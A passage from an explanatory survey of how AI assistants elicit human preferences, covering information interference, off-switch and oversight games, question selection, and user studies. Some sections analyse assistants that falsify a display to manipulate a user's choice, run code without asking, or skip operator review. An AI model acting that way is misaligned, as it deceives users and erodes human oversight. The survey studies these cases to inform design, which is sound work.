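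Yet the user can learn more from the shorter list than from the full one if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, because she can then tell which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore add a second definition, which applies to whole policies. A policy interferes if, at some step, the assistant could have behaved differently, with the same effects, and left a person who knew its policy better informed. By this definition, the filtering assistant's policy does not interfere, although its individual actions do. Every assistance game has at least one optimal pair of policies without interference at the policy level, which is how the classic result about free information extends to two players.

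The policy-level definition also covers omissions. If an assistant knows that a door is locked, it can show this to a person by visibly trying the handle. Trying the handle changes nothing else, so not trying it counts as interference.

The user who installs CUDA can pick a version that works without knowing the assistant's policy. But if she doesn't know it, she may conclude that the missing versions are no longer available, and tell that to a colleague whose machine needs one of them. The game ends when she makes her choice, so the model leaves out this harm.

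### Hiding information as a way of asking

An assistant may also interfere because the person knows something it needs to know. Suppose a user has to pick one of two computers in a cluster. Some computers are built around graphics processors (GPUs) and others around ordinary processors (CPUs), which may be made by AMD or Intel. She cares a lot about the type of processor and a little about the make. Later, the assistant must choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her.

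Today both available computers are CPU machines. If the user sees this, she will pick the brand she likes, and the assistant will learn nothing about whether she prefers GPUs. But the assistant can make one look like a GPU machine and watch which one she picks.

Getting the make she likes today is worth 1, and getting the right kind of machine later is worth 10. If she is equally likely to prefer either kind, the honest display earns 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 on average. The false display earns ½ × 1 + 10 = 10.5, because she gets the make she likes only half the time but the assistant learns which kind of machine to choose for her later.

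The assistant wouldn't need the false display if the user treated today's choice as a code, picking the first computer if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs. This would also earn 10.5, but she and the assistant would have to agree on the code first. Emmons and colleagues prove that in every optimal pair of policies for this game, either the person doesn't simply pick what she likes or the assistant interferes under both definitions.

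For Dana, the equivalent might be an assistant that shows her friends as offline one evening to test whether she stays up for the game or for the company. It might well learn the answer, but if she found out about the test, she would probably stop trusting what it showed her, and her later choices would be harder to interpret.

### Giving both sides a way to talk

The assistant could instead ask the person what they want. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking about every decision would be cumbersome when the assistant makes many, but they also study what happens when the person and the assistant can send each other messages.

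If the assistant can send messages to the person, it doesn't need to filter the CUDA list, because it can say which versions are compatible. Those messages don't help with the cluster, where the person has the missing information. If messages can go both ways, every assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere by either definition, and the person takes what she sees at face value and picks what she likes. In the cluster, she would tell the assistant that she prefers GPUs and then pick her favourite make. That earns 1 + 10 = 11, slightly more than either the false display or the code.

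This is a good argument for giving people a direct way to state their preferences. Without one, the assistant has to learn a person's preferences from the same choices she makes to get what she wants. Either she accepts a worse option to show what she prefers, or the assistant changes what she sees so that her choice reveals it.

However, the theorem shows only that an honest optimal pair exists. Other pairs that involve interference may do just as well, and the theorem doesn't predict which one a trained system would learn. It also assumes that sending messages takes no time or effort, that messages can carry everything the sender has observed, and that the receiver understands them perfectly. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that communication takes people time and effort and that people and assistants will sometimes misunderstand each other. They expect interference to matter in practice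 even when an assistant can send text messages. The model also assumes that the person knows exactly what she wants, and Dana may not.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues study an assistant that can act, switch itself off, or wait for the human to decide. They find that more communication never lowers the payoff the assistant and human share, but that adding a limited communication channel can make the best assistant defer to the human less often.

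In one example, an assistant writes code to delete some files. The code suits only one version of the user's operating system, either the old or the new. The assistant knows which version the code suits, and the user knows which version she has.

| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | 5 |

If all four cases are equally likely and the assistant always asks before running the code, the user does best to refuse on the old system, where the code might crash her computer, and agree on the new one. This gives an average payoff of 1. The assistant can raise the average to 1.75 by running old-version code without asking and asking only about new-version code, while the user follows the same rule. The assistant overrides her judgement in half the cases because she can only answer yes or no and doesn't know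 which code she is answering about.

A request for review also helps only if the person knows what it means. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that the shelf is about to collapse, but the warehouse operator thinks there is only a 30% chance that the move is dangerous. The move is worth 430 if it is safe and −840 if it isn't, so she expects it to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 on average and would approve it even if the robot asked her to check. The robot expects her to approve, and asking would reduce the payoff by 100, so it goes ahead without asking and the shelf falls. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, it would ask, she would stop it, and they would lose only 100.

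### Hiding details from people who make mistakes

The communication theorem assumes that the person makes no mistakes. When the person does make mistakes, an assistant can have a reason to hide information even if neither side has anything to tell the other.

Suppose a user must run a command with one of two options, called flags. The wrong flag is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says which flag is better but not by how much. With only the summary, she expects the better flag to be worth 4, the average of 1 and 7. Showing her the summary counts as interference because it omits information that the manual reveals.

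A perfect chooser would average 4 with either document. Emmons and colleagues assume instead that the user follows the Boltzmann model, in which people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With β = 1, the manual gives her an average of

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 7 \cdot \frac{e^7}{e^7+1} + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 \cdot \frac{e}{e+1} \approx 3.86$$

and the summary gives her

$$4 \cdot \frac{e^4}{e^4+1} \approx 3.93$$

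A user with the manual picks the wrong flag about 27% of the time when the difference is 1 and almost never when it is 7. With the summary, the difference always looks like 4, and she picks the wrong flag only about 2% of the time. Emmons and colleagues can construct a game like this for any positive β by adjusting the payoffs.

With these payoffs, though, the summary is worse for people who make a lot of mistakes. At β = 0.1, the manual averages about 2.60 and the summary about 2.39. Such a person is often wrong whatever she reads, and knowing that 7 is at stake makes her more careful when it matters most. The summary is better only when β is above about 0.77. Its advantage also depends on the missing detail never changing which flag is better. If it could, a sufficiently reliable person would do better with the full manual.

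Emmons and colleagues suggest that the manual is harder to use because it is long and easy to misread. But the formula doesn't include length, so under it a one-line note with the exact values would cause just as many mistakes. The argument therefore depends on the Boltzmann model correctly explaining why people choose the lower-valued option. A user might pick the "wrong" flag when the difference is small because her team always uses it, and the assistant's reward function might leave that out. By making the difference look larger, the summary would then suppress a real preference that the assistant had mistaken for an error.

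Economists have found a similar result for people with limited attention. In *Optimal Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) imagine a teacher preparing a student for an exam in which each answer is true, false or uncertain. Learning takes effort, so the student may ignore some of what the teacher provides. If learning is moderately hard, the teacher can raise the student's score by withholding some information to focus the student on what matters most. If the world has only two possible states, full disclosure is always best, because the student can't focus on the wrong distinction.

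The teacher in this model cares only about the score, while the student also cares about the effort. Taking both into account, the student is never worse off with more information, because the student can always ignore it, so an assistant that shared all of the student's goals would have no reason to withhold anything. In the flag example, by contrast, the assistant and the user have the same goals, and the assistant hides the details only because the user makes mistakes.

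### How much to hide

When an assistant hides information to pass on what it knows, it can also keep the person from using what she knows. Emmons and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated shopping game with five products. Each product has two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The person sees only the first quality of each product. The assistant sees the second quality of some of them and can hide products before she chooses. For any given number of hidden products, its best strategy is to hide those with the lowest second quality, counting any it can't see as 0.5.

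They ran 30,000 trials for each setting and varied both β and how much the assistant could see. The exact averages can also be calculated from the rules of the game at the extremes, where the person either always picks the best visible product or picks at random.

| How the person picks | Second qualities the assistant sees | Hide 0 | Hide 1 | Hide 2 | Hide 3 | Hide 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
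| Best visible product | 0 | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Best visible product | 2 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| Best visible product | 5 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| At random | 2 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.21 |

The simulations followed the same pattern. When the assistant had no private knowledge, hiding products only did harm, and the more it knew, the more it gained by hiding them. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for her. It did best by hiding fewer when her choices were more reliable.

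Even the best filtering helps the person less than telling her what the assistant knows. If the assistant saw all five second qualities and could tell her what they were, she could add each product's two qualities and pick the highest total. Her average would then be about 1.48, compared with at most 1.42 when the assistant can only hide products.

No people took part in these simulations. The closest evidence from human subjects comes from *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,600 people played a game about containing a wildfire. An AI scored the burning squares on a map and let players choose only among those with scores close to the best. With the right amount of narrowing, players did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI alone. This supports the idea that an AI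 can improve people's decisions by offering fewer options while leaving room for their judgement. It is weaker evidence about hiding information or learning preferences, because players could see the squares they weren't allowed to choose, and the game's designers had already decided what counted as success.

Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they withhold information and let users override them. Below the CUDA list, the assistant could note that it has hidden three incompatible versions and provide a button to show them. In the cluster example, it could tell the user that neither computer has a GPU and ask which one they would pick if one of them did.

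## How elicitation interfaces choose and present questions

An assistant can waste people's time by asking questions whose answers it could have predicted or questions they can't answer. Many systems that choose their own questions avoid both mistakes by calculating each question's expected information gain.

### Choosing the most informative question

The system keeps a probability for each set of preferences the person might have. For every question it could ask, it predicts how likely each answer is, using a model of how people choose, usually the Boltzmann model. It asks the question that would reduce its uncertainty most on average, updates its probabilities based on the reply, and repeats the process.

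Researchers measure this uncertainty as entropy. If the possible answers have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss, 0.47 bits for a yes-or-no answer with a 90% chance of being "no", and 0 for an answer the system already knows. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), which studies robots that show people several movements and ask which they like best, the expected information gain of a question *Q* is

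$$\mathrm{EIG}(Q) = H(a \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(a \mid \theta, Q)\big]$$

Here *a* is the person's answer, *θ* is what they want, and *H*(*a* | *Q*) is the system's uncertainty about the answer. The formula subtracts the average uncertainty that would remain if *θ* were known, which comes only from the person's hesitation and mistakes. A good question therefore has an answer that is hard for the system to predict but easy for the person to give.

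Suppose Dana's assistant can ask one of two questions. It could ask whether she stays up mainly for the game or mainly for her friends. It considers these equally likely, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. But she has never thought about it and would answer wrongly 20% of the time, so 0.72 bits are noise and the assistant gains only 0.28 bits. Or it could ask whether it may message her friends for her. It is 90% sure she will say no, so the answer has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, but she knows what she wants and the assistant gains all of it. The second question therefore teaches the assistant more, even though its answer is easier to predict.

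An older method, volume removal, favours questions expected to eliminate the most candidate preferences, regardless of how hard they are to answer. This is a problem when, for example, a question offers two identical movements. The robot can't predict which one a person will pick, but the person can only pick at random, so the information gain is 1 − 1 = 0. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two methods on driving, throwing and robot-arm tasks, with simulated users and with real users who each answered 15 questions from each method. Robots that maximised information gain learned faster in every case, partly because their questions drew fewer wrong answers early on.

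A system can also make a question easier to answer by offering options that differ more. Suppose the assistant thinks an early night is worth either 4 more or 4 less to Dana than a late one, with equal probability. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she would pick the one she prefers 98% of the time, and her answer would provide 0.87 bits of information. If the choice were between eleven o'clock and half past, and the difference in value were 0.5, she would pick the one she prefers 62% of the time, and her answer would provide 0.04 bits. A system that chooses questions to maximise information therefore tends to offer exaggerated options.

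### Information that changes a decision

Information gain measures how much the assistant learns, but not whether learning it makes a difference. Suppose the assistant will choose between two evening plans, one for someone who stays up for the game and one for someone who stays up for her friends. The right plan is worth 10 and the wrong one −5. Choosing now is worth 2.5 on average, and following an answer that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, so asking gains 4.5. If the right messaging setting is worth only 1 and the wrong one 0, asking about that gains just 0.1. The question about the game therefore has 45 times the value of information, even though the question about messages has the higher information gain.

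Many systems maximise information gain anyway, because it requires only a model of how people answer. Calculating the value of information also requires specifying which decisions the system will face and how much each outcome matters. Looking only one question ahead can also be misleading, since two answers together may change a decision that neither would change alone. But when an assistant's next decision is already known and it will ask only a few questions, there is good reason to calculate their value.

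### Questions that show what the system has learned

People also learn about a system from what it asks. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot learning to put away dishes. It has learned from earlier answers to stack them, but not how high to carry them. Its most informative question contrasts a movement that stays close to the table and stacks the dishes with one that stays high and never stacks them. The answer will show which height the person prefers, but anyone watching would think the robot was still unsure about stacking.

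Habibian and colleagues assume that people infer what a robot knows from what its options have in common. They summarise the robot's knowledge as the average and spread of each feature across the movements it might choose. For instance, these movements might miss the stack by an average of 0, with a spread of 0, and carry the dishes at an average height of 0.5, with a spread of 0.3. The person tries to estimate these numbers from the questions.

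If the robot chose questions only to reveal what it has learned, it would show two similar movements that both stack the dishes, and the answer would tell it almost nothing about height. The compromise is to stack the dishes in both movements but first lift them high in one. Habibian and colleagues tested this in simulations, online surveys and in-person studies. Questions chosen only to inform the robot, or only to reveal its learning to people, did no better than random questions at the other goal. With the compromise, the robot learned as quickly as with the leading methods and also kept people informed about its learning.

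This could help Dana catch a mistake. If her assistant had wrongly concluded that she wants no limits at weekends, it might offer her two plans that both leave weekends free. She could then correct the assistant, even though the question was about something else.

### Asking in ordinary language

All these methods need a designer to list the features that might matter, such as the height of a plate. Language models can ask about things that nobody listed. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model asks the questions and then predicts the person's judgements from the conversation. In one example, someone who describes their taste in news mentions science and finance. They say that they play tennis and read a lot about it only when the model asks about hobbies.

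Li and colleagues tested GATE with 388 people on three tasks. GPT-4 had to predict which of 16 articles a person would like, in which of 28 situations they would accept stealing a loaf of bread, and which of 54 email addresses they would consider valid. Each person first spent five minutes giving GPT-4 information. Some answered open-ended questions, some answered yes-or-no questions, and some judged examples GPT-4 made up. Others wrote a description of their preferences or, for the news task, labelled existing articles. The score was the probability GPT-4 assigned to the person's actual judgements, with extra credit for improving quickly.

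Open-ended questions worked better than written descriptions for news and email, and about equally well for the bread task. For news, they also worked better than labelling. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less. With only 20 to 30 people for each method on each task, the study could easily have missed smaller differences. All the participants were English speakers from the United States. Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask something informative and easy to answer, rather than having it calculate information gain. In early trials they let people talk to it freely, but it tended to repeat itself or lose track of the task, so they restricted it to one type of question at a time.

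GATE stores what it learns only in the transcript, so the model must reinterpret the whole conversation for every decision. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) introduces CLIPR, which instead uses a language model to turn the conversation into a short list of readable rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold." CLIPR looks through sample requests for differences between options that the person hasn't yet commented on, and asks about those differences. If its decisions later become unusually inaccurate, it can ask again and propose revised rules, which it adopts only if they do at least as well as the current ones on the decisions the person has judged since the last change.

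Thirty people aged 18 to 30 tried CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER (an earlier method that learns from corrections) on kitchen requests such as choosing a drink.

| Method | Requests like those in the sample | Unfamiliar requests |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 84% right | 87% right |
| GATE | 70% right | 85% right |
| CIPHER | 61% right | 81% right |

CLIPR's lead over GATE on unfamiliar requests was not statistically significant. CLIPR also received feedback on whether its decisions were right as it went along, while GATE relied on the opening conversation, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference came from writing rules. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay fixed. In tests where a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, the check on new rules rejected most of the bad changes. But if Dana really changed her mind, the same check could reject a correct new rule because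 it fitted her older decisions less well.

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines natural language with explicit probabilities to recommend investment portfolios. The system keeps 200 weighted guesses about how much an investor cares about things like risk and fees. It can ask the investor to choose between two portfolios, say which of two concerns matters more, or confirm a firm rule. It scores possible questions mainly by the expected reduction in uncertainty about how the investor would rank the portfolios, and a language model words the highest-scoring question. The model also converts the investor's free-form comments into evidence about these guesses.

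This score is closer to the value of information, because a detail that wouldn't affect the ranking doesn't add to it. However, settling which portfolios come 74th and 75th raises the score as much as settling which come first and second.

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five invented investors simulated by a language model, with 75 portfolios to choose from and 50 runs for each investor. After one question, GUIDE's average regret was 0.28, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 for two earlier systems. After five questions it was 0.04, more than 90% lower than theirs. GUIDE started well because it had survey data about real investors and an opening phase for finding out what mattered to each one, not because it could ask several kinds of questions. A version with the same data and opening phase that could ask only for choices between two portfolios also began at 0.28.

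For two of the investors, the simpler version also ended with lower regret. Tiwari and colleagues think some of the full system's later questions looked informative but disturbed estimates that were already good. All the investors were invented, and their preferences were weighted sums of portfolio features, much like those GUIDE assumes. A real person's preferences might not fit that form.

### Asking about what demonstrations left unclear

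A system can use a person's past behavior to decide what to ask them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person guides a robot arm as it carries a cup of coffee across a table. The person always keeps the cup upright, but its distance from a laptop varies. They may not care about the laptop, or they may be too busy with the cup to think about it.

Merker and colleagues use a version of the Boltzmann model in which each feature *i* has its own β, so the probability of a movement *ξ* becomes

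$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\xi)\Big)$$

where *ϕ*ᵢ measures the feature, such as distance from the laptop, and *θ*ᵢ is how much the person cares about it. If either *β*ᵢ or *θ*ᵢ is 0, the feature has no effect on the movement, so demonstrations can't distinguish inattention from indifference. This is a small case of the general problem of separating wants from mistakes.

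Their robot first simulates how much each feature varies when a demonstrator is trying to control it and when they are not. It compares the real demonstrations with these patterns, while a language model rules out features that people are unlikely to care about. Then it names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. When learning from these, it gives the named feature a high *β*ᵢ and the others a low one.

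Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Before giving new demonstrations, they heard which feature the robot was unsure about, watched what it had learned so far, or got no guidance. On a scale where the full range of possible rewards is 1, naming the feature improved the robot's performance by about 0.02, while performance fell slightly in the other two conditions. But when all three conditions used the same weighting, the differences were no longer significant. The main benefit of naming a feature may therefore be that it gives the robot information about what the person was paying attention to.

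People did not find demonstrations less work to give when the robot named the feature, and they did not clearly prefer this method. Five liked it best, five preferred to watch the robot's attempt, and two preferred no guidance. The study didn't test whether the robot could find the right feature, because the researchers made sure it always named the right one. They also told everyone in advance to keep the cup away from the laptop, so the study didn't test what happens when people don't care about the feature.

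### When to guess, list the possibilities or ask

A question isn't the only way to deal with an unclear request. If someone asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, an assistant can guess that they mean the men's team, give the answers for both the men's and women's teams, or ask which they mean. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model to choose among these according to

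$$\text{reward} = \text{accuracy} - c_q \times \text{questions asked} - c_w \times \text{words in the answer}$$

with accuracy measured from 0 to 100. Suppose either asking or giving both answers would raise expected accuracy by 10 points. Asking is worthwhile if a question costs 2 points, but not if it costs 20. If giving both answers takes 12 extra words, it costs 1.2 points at 0.1 per word and 60 points at 5 per word. When both costs are high, the model should guess. The costs can reflect the situation. For example, someone who is driving can't easily deal with a long answer, so extra words should cost more.

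The experiments used Gemma 2, a fairly small model. On general-knowledge questions, the untrained model asked for clarification more often as the penalty for asking rose. After training, it asked less often as the penalty rose, even at penalties not used in training. On questions about financial documents, the trained model asked about 43% of the time when the question was ambiguous and 21% when it wasn't. Its accuracy on the ambiguous questions was 66, compared with 63 for an untrained model that always asked.

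In these tests, another language model played a user with an exact meaning in mind, and the assistant was told the penalties. Berant and colleagues leave it to future work to infer from a real person's behaviour how much they mind being asked a question.

People often have no exact meaning in mind when they describe what they want. In an example from *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026), someone wants to rank essays by originality, which could mean new ideas, an unusual style or an unusual structure. Holter and colleagues call a description soft if it allows many reasonable interpretations. They found that people broadly agree on which descriptions are softer, and that people interpret softer descriptions in more ways. Their system estimates softness to decide whether to ask for clarification or go ahead and write a program that scores each text. Because originality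 has no single correct definition, they present the program only as one explicit interpretation, which the user can inspect and change. They compared the system with an ordinary chatbot in an exploratory study with 32 people.

### Controls for preferences people haven't put into words

The same question can produce different evidence depending on how the screen presents it. In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) argues that alignment researchers too often treat the interface as a minor detail. The people who rated answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked between four and nine answers at once. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons, but these overlap so much that the engineers had to change the training process to use them well. Shi also describes an interface that breaks two long answers into separate claims and links the similar ones,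 so people can see where the answers differ.

Other interfaces give people controls to adjust. In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) built a writing tool that finds ways to vary a draft before the writer asks for any. It has a language model write 30 versions of the same text and finds up to three directions in the model's internal activity along which the versions differ most. A second model compares the texts at the two ends of each direction and labels the direction, for example as "Formality" or "Directness". The writer sees each direction as a slider, and moving the slider shifts the first model's internal activity in that direction while the model writes a new draft.

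Sixteen people revised texts with the sliders and with an ordinary chatbot. All of them said the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, and 15 said they wouldn't have thought to ask for those changes. One wanted the description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable and couldn't find the word for it until a slider labelled "Dissonance" appeared. Tasks took 3.2 minutes on average with the sliders and 5.7 with the chatbot, and people felt equally successful with both.

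Even so, participants split eight to eight on whether they would rather use the tool or the chatbot for their own writing. Those who chose the chatbot valued being able to say exactly what they wanted. The full tool also accepts written instructions, but Mallavarapu and Gu had participants rely on the sliders so that the study could test the sliders separately. They did not compare the tool with one whose sliders a designer had chosen in advance, so they can't say how much of the benefit came from discovering the directions and how much from having sliders at all. Some participants also noticed that a slider changed more than its label suggested.

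### Designing how an interface asks

Generated interfaces raise the same problem on a larger scale, because the model makes many decisions the user never mentioned. Kim and colleagues showed finished interfaces to ten people, who requested 332 changes. The largest group, 123, concerned what a component did. Others concerned how a component represented information, how much it showed, or whether it should be there. For the same pie chart of a budget, one person wanted to click through to more detail, another wanted a plain list, and a third saw no use for the chart.

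Some people could say what they wanted but still wouldn't have asked for it. One was afraid the system would misunderstand which part he meant and redesign everything. Kim and colleagues used these reactions, earlier research and their own experiments to derive six dimensions along which an interface can vary how it asks. They built DITTO, a system that generates an interface, looks for decisions the user hasn't settled, and adds questions or other marks to some of them. For example, it might highlight a weekly budget it has assumed so the user can correct it. Twelve people used DITTO for three tasks each.

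| Dimension | What the designer decides | What happened with DITTO |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | How finished the interface looks | Rough sketches felt easier to change, and people responded to 47% of them |
| Saliency | How noticeable a question is | People responded to 50% of prominent marks and 37% of quiet ones |
| Amount | How much to ask at once | Asking more didn't consistently bring more responses |
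| Frequency | Whether a question comes back | People responded to 24% of marks at first sight and 13–15% when they reappeared |
| Assertiveness | How hard to push for an answer | People generally preferred suggested alternatives to marks that only showed uncertainty |
| Placement | Which part of the interface a question points to | A mark on one component made it clear what an answer would change |

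DITTO showed 330 marks, and people responded to 139 of them. Of the 169 preferences whose origins they rated, they said 63% had emerged when they saw a mark and had not already been on their minds. They welcomed the marks they ignored about as much as the ones they used, with average ratings of 3.97 and 3.98 out of 5. Some had looked at the alternatives and decided they liked what they had. An assistant would therefore be wrong to treat every ignored question as unwelcome.

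Kim and colleagues suggest that a system should adapt how it asks questions to the person more than to the task. In their data, the person accounted for 43% of the variation in how welcome questions were, and the task for only 4%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if the 36 ratings were random, the 12 people would still account for about 31% of the variation on average, and the three tasks for about 6%. The differences between people were not statistically significant. Better evidence is that people who welcomed questions in their first two sessions tended to welcome them in the third. Three participants then used DITTO for several more days, and all three preferred to keep a single profile of how they liked to be asked, which they could adjust for particular tasks.

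Kim and colleagues did not compare DITTO with a system that asked no questions, or check whether the finished interfaces helped people do their tasks better. The study shows that people will express preferences when an interface prompts them to, but those preferences depended heavily on the alternatives it offered. When people used a mark to express a preference, they picked an alternative that DITTO had suggested 79% of the time.

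## What experiments show about choices, statements and approval

Dana's assistant could learn from what she does at night, from instructions she writes for it, or from how she rates its suggestions. These sources often conflict. Researchers have begun to measure how well each one predicts people's later choices and how far it departs from what they say they value.

### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

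Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people tell an AI more about their preferences by choosing or by writing. The analysis included 267 adults in the United States. Each person first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, which paid different amounts with different probabilities. They then wrote a prompt for an AI that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves.

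Ellis and Huang gave the first 13 choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, and the written prompt to another. They counted how many of the new choices each copy predicted correctly. People had a reason to write carefully because their bonus could depend on a lottery the AI picked for them.

| What the prediction was based on | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
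| Two of the person's easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The gap between 74% with the person's choices and 71% with the prompt is small but statistically significant. The AI predicted 65% of choices with no information about the person, so the prompt added about 6 points and seeing the person's choices added about 9. The economic model's lead over the AI that saw the choices was not statistically significant.

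Two choices between hard-to-rank lotteries gave the AI as much information as the whole prompt, as did two choices from questions designed to reveal departures from standard theory. Two easy choices gave it less, probably because most people answer easy questions the same way. A system that picks questions for their expected information gain would avoid easy ones for that reason.

Ellis and Huang think the prompts fell short because people find it hard to put their preferences into words. To test this, they had Claude write a prompt for each person, using that person's 13 choices and the same instructions. These prompts predicted the new choices about as well as the 13 choices did. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. Claude referred more often to "expected" and "value", while people wrote more about the "highest" payment and the "chance" of getting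 it.

The results were similar when the researchers repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, except that the prompts GPT-5.4 wrote were no better than people's own. With the prompts Claude had written, GPT-5.4 predicted 74% of the choices. So a written prompt can capture most of what the choices reveal, but some AI systems are better than others at writing one.

The averages also hide large differences between people. Choices worked better for 46% of people, prompts worked better for 28%, and the two worked equally well for the rest. When Ellis and Huang asked people which of the two an AI should use to choose for them, only 56% of those for whom one worked better picked that one, not significantly more than chance. Most people picked the one they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. Dana might therefore be wrong even if she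 is confident that her instructions describe her better than her past choices do.

A designer could give the AI both the choices and the prompt, but the AI would still have to decide what to do when they conflict. For Claude, they pointed to different lotteries in 25% of cases. When Claude had both, it followed the prompt in 67% of those cases. GPT-5.4 followed the prompt in 49% of its own conflicting cases. Two assistants with the same information about Dana could therefore treat her differently because they run on different models.

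### What it means to predict a choice correctly

Ellis and Huang measured success by comparing the AI's predictions with further choices people made. This test favours past choices as a source of evidence about preferences, because anything that affects people's choices without reflecting what they want is likely to affect both sets. If someone makes the same mistake in both halves of the experiment, an AI that predicts the mistake is scored as correct.

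Some of the questions tested for a pattern that many economists consider a mistake. Suppose a person chooses $10 for certain over an 80% chance of $14, but then chooses a 20% chance of $14 over a 25% chance of $10. The second pair of options is the first with both chances of winning divided by four, so under the standard theory of choice under risk, the person should choose the same prize both times. Economists call the switch the common ratio effect. It might be an error, or the person might care about certainty for its own sake.

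If taking the safer option is an error, the person might write "pick the higher average payment" because they want the AI to choose better than they do. The AI would then take the 80% chance of $14, and the researchers would count this against the prompt whenever the person had taken the safer option. People wrote their prompts for an AI that would act on their behalf, and nobody told them that its decisions would be compared with theirs.

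This matters because the advantage of choices was concentrated among people who showed such patterns. The two sources did not differ significantly for people who showed none, and the advantage was about six points larger for those who showed all four patterns the experiment could detect. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. But the same result would appear if they made more mistakes and left them out of their prompts. The success of the AI-written prompts doesn't settle which explanation is right, because Claude wrote them from the choices and would have described any regular mistakes too.

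The easy questions are better evidence that people have trouble writing prompts. In each one, one lottery was clearly better or paid much more on average, so few people would want an AI to pick the other. The AI matched 99% of people's choices on these questions when it used past choices and 95% when it used prompts, so some prompts must have misled it even when there was little doubt about what the person wanted.

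Lotteries also offer little temptation. Dana's game would be a harder test, because an AI that learned from her evenings would correctly predict that she plays until two, while an AI that followed her instructions would predict wrongly on five nights out of seven. Ellis and Huang leave such cases to future work and note that the person's true preferences may be unclear in them. They also did not test an assistant that asks open-ended questions, which might draw out things people leave out of a prompt.

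### Changing how people answer

People may also answer questions differently than the algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to fix this by changing how people answer instead of changing the algorithm.

In their experiments, people watched short clips of a van driving around a grid and said which of two clips they preferred. Most RLHF algorithms assume that people judge such clips by partial return, the total reward collected during the clip. People might instead judge by regret, which measures how much worse the clip is than the best the van could have done:

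$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

Here *V*\* is the most reward the van could still collect from a given position. The formula works when every action has a predictable result.

Suppose a van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 point per coin and gains 50 points for reaching its destination. Each coin can be collected only once. The destination is five moves away, so the best possible total is 45. In one clip, the van makes three moves in the wrong direction and collects three coins. Its partial return is 0, and it is now eight moves from the destination, so it can still earn 42. Its regret is 45 − (0 + 42) = 3. In the other clip, the van makes three moves towards the destination. Its partial return is −3, but it can still earn 48, so its regret is 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0.

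Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, someone who judges by partial return will prefer the coins 95% of the time, and someone who judges by regret will prefer the direct route 95% of the time. Both can want the same things from the van. But an algorithm that assumes partial return may infer that a person who prefers the direct route dislikes coins.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught everyone the scoring rules, so the researchers knew what people were trying to achieve. They then tried three ways of changing how people judged the clips: displaying each clip's partial return or regret, training people to calculate and use one of these numbers, or changing only the wording of the question. In a further experiment, they trained people on the van game and then asked about a spaceship game with different scoring. The table shows how often people's answers agreed with each way of judging, first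 without the change and then with it.

| What the researchers did | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number | 48.6% to 75.3% | 55.9% to 75.8% |
| Trained people to use it | 53.7% to 75.5% | 68.8% to 75.4% |
| Trained people, then changed the game | 60.0% to 86.3% | 72.9% to 72.6% |
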